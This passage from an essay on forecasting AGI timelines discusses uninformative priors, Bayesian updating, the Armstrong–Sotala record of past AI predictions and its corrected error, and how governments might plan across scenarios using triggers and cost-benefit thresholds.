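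The formula also leaves out nearly everything people have learned about AI. Davidson describes it as the view of someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since heard only how much effort went into AI and that AGI hasn't arrived. This person has never heard of GPT-6 Astra, scaling laws or time horizons. In 2021 Davidson thought this made the formula's near-term forecasts too high, because AI systems were still far from AGI. Five years later, the evidence of rapid progress is a reason to think it makes them too low.

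A forecaster can add such evidence using Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds by how much more likely the evidence is if AGI is near than if it isn't. Suppose progress like that of the past few years would be ten times as likely if AGI were less than ten years away. Davidson's 2.6 percent then becomes 21 percent, and Laplace's 12.3 percent becomes 58 percent. The factor of ten is invented, and estimating the real one would require some idea of how AI progresses, which the formula was meant to make unnecessary. Two people who agreed completely about the evidence but started from these two priors would still disagree widely.

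### The record of past predictions

Another way to judge confidence is to see how earlier forecasters did. In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 257 statements about the future of AI, made from 1950 onwards. Of these, 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI, and Armstrong and Sotala reduced each timeline to a single date. More than a third of those dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. They also tested a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives, and found no support for it.

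The study's best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, was a mistake. Katja Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to how Armstrong and Sotala had set up and interpreted a spreadsheet. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, confirmed that a misunderstanding about what his data codes meant had led to the false conclusion. He added that Grace could find the error only because he and Armstrong had published their data. Ten years later, Sarma and colleagues repeat the finding in their review for RAND as evidence that expert forecasts deserve little trust.

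The cluster at 15 to 25 years doesn't depend on that comparison. Nor does it make such forecasts worthless, though many people think it does because they take it as proof that AI is always twenty years away. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay gives the example of someone who rolls a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. That person should expect to need 20 rolls, and after any number of failures should still expect to need 20 more. The forecast is sound even though it never gets shorter, including just before it comes true.

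But this defence requires a known, constant chance, and nobody knows the chance for AGI. If it had been 1 in 20 every year since 1956, there would have been only a 6 percent chance of reaching 2012 without success, so a forecaster should have begun to suspect that the true chance was lower. Under Laplace's rule, the time until AGI becomes more likely than not grows with each year of failure, from 11 years after 10 years of research to 57 years after 56 years. The repeated forecasts of twenty years don't show whether forecasters had good news about AI to offset the failures or just chose a date near enough to be exciting but too far away to embarrass them.

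The sample has other limits. People who publish a date for AI are probably more optimistic than those who don't, and reducing a vague statement to one year takes judgement. Comparing failed predictions with newer ones is also misleading, because the failures were bound to include few long forecasts. By 2012, for example, a prediction made in 1990 could have failed only if it gave AI less than 22 years. Sincere predictions of AI within a generation have often been wrong, but we can't tell from this record how often the current ones will be.

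### Planning for several scenarios

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to prepare for a range of possible futures instead of looking for the right date. Military planners similarly prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on how likely it is. Some measures, such as hiring technical experts and building the capacity to test new models, are useful whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050, while others make sense only on certain timelines. Retraining can wait until AI affects jobs, but governments need to set up the programmes beforehand.

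They also recommend choosing triggers in advance for reassessing the plan, such as AI completing software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or AI having substantially automated more than half of AI research. Yudkowsky's essay gives a good reason to agree on such signs early. In a 1968 experiment, Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75 percent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it reported it only 10 percent of the time. A fire alarm gets people to leave because each of them knows that the others have heard it too. Yudkowsky expects that no sign of AGI will work like that, because people will dispute every sign until AGI is running.

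Sarma and colleagues are wary of letting their triggers set off an automatic response. AI has already passed professional exams and saturated benchmarks that were meant to last for years, and no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. A trigger also needs to be defined as exactly as a forecast. The one about software projects has no required success rate, and the choice of rate could move the date it is met by months. A government might reasonably commit only to holding a review within, say, sixty days, since it can't know beforehand what the right response will be.

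Planners still need probabilities. They have to decide how much to spend and which scenarios to leave out, and they usually leave out those they think too unlikely. Some people argue for preparing mainly for early AGI, because being caught unprepared would be worse than preparing too soon. Sarma and colleagues answer that this argument, taken to extremes, could justify almost any expense, and that hasty regulation can protect large companies and discourage useful research.

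Suppose a programme costs $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of damage if AGI arrives within ten years, but would otherwise be wasted. On average it pays for itself if the chance of AGI in that time is above 5 percent. A government that accepted Laplace's 12.3 percent would fund it, and one that accepted Davidson's 2.6 percent would not. If the programme cost $200 million, the chance would need to be above only 1 percent, and both governments would fund it without having to settle which prior is right. They would still have to agree that the chance is above 1 percent.
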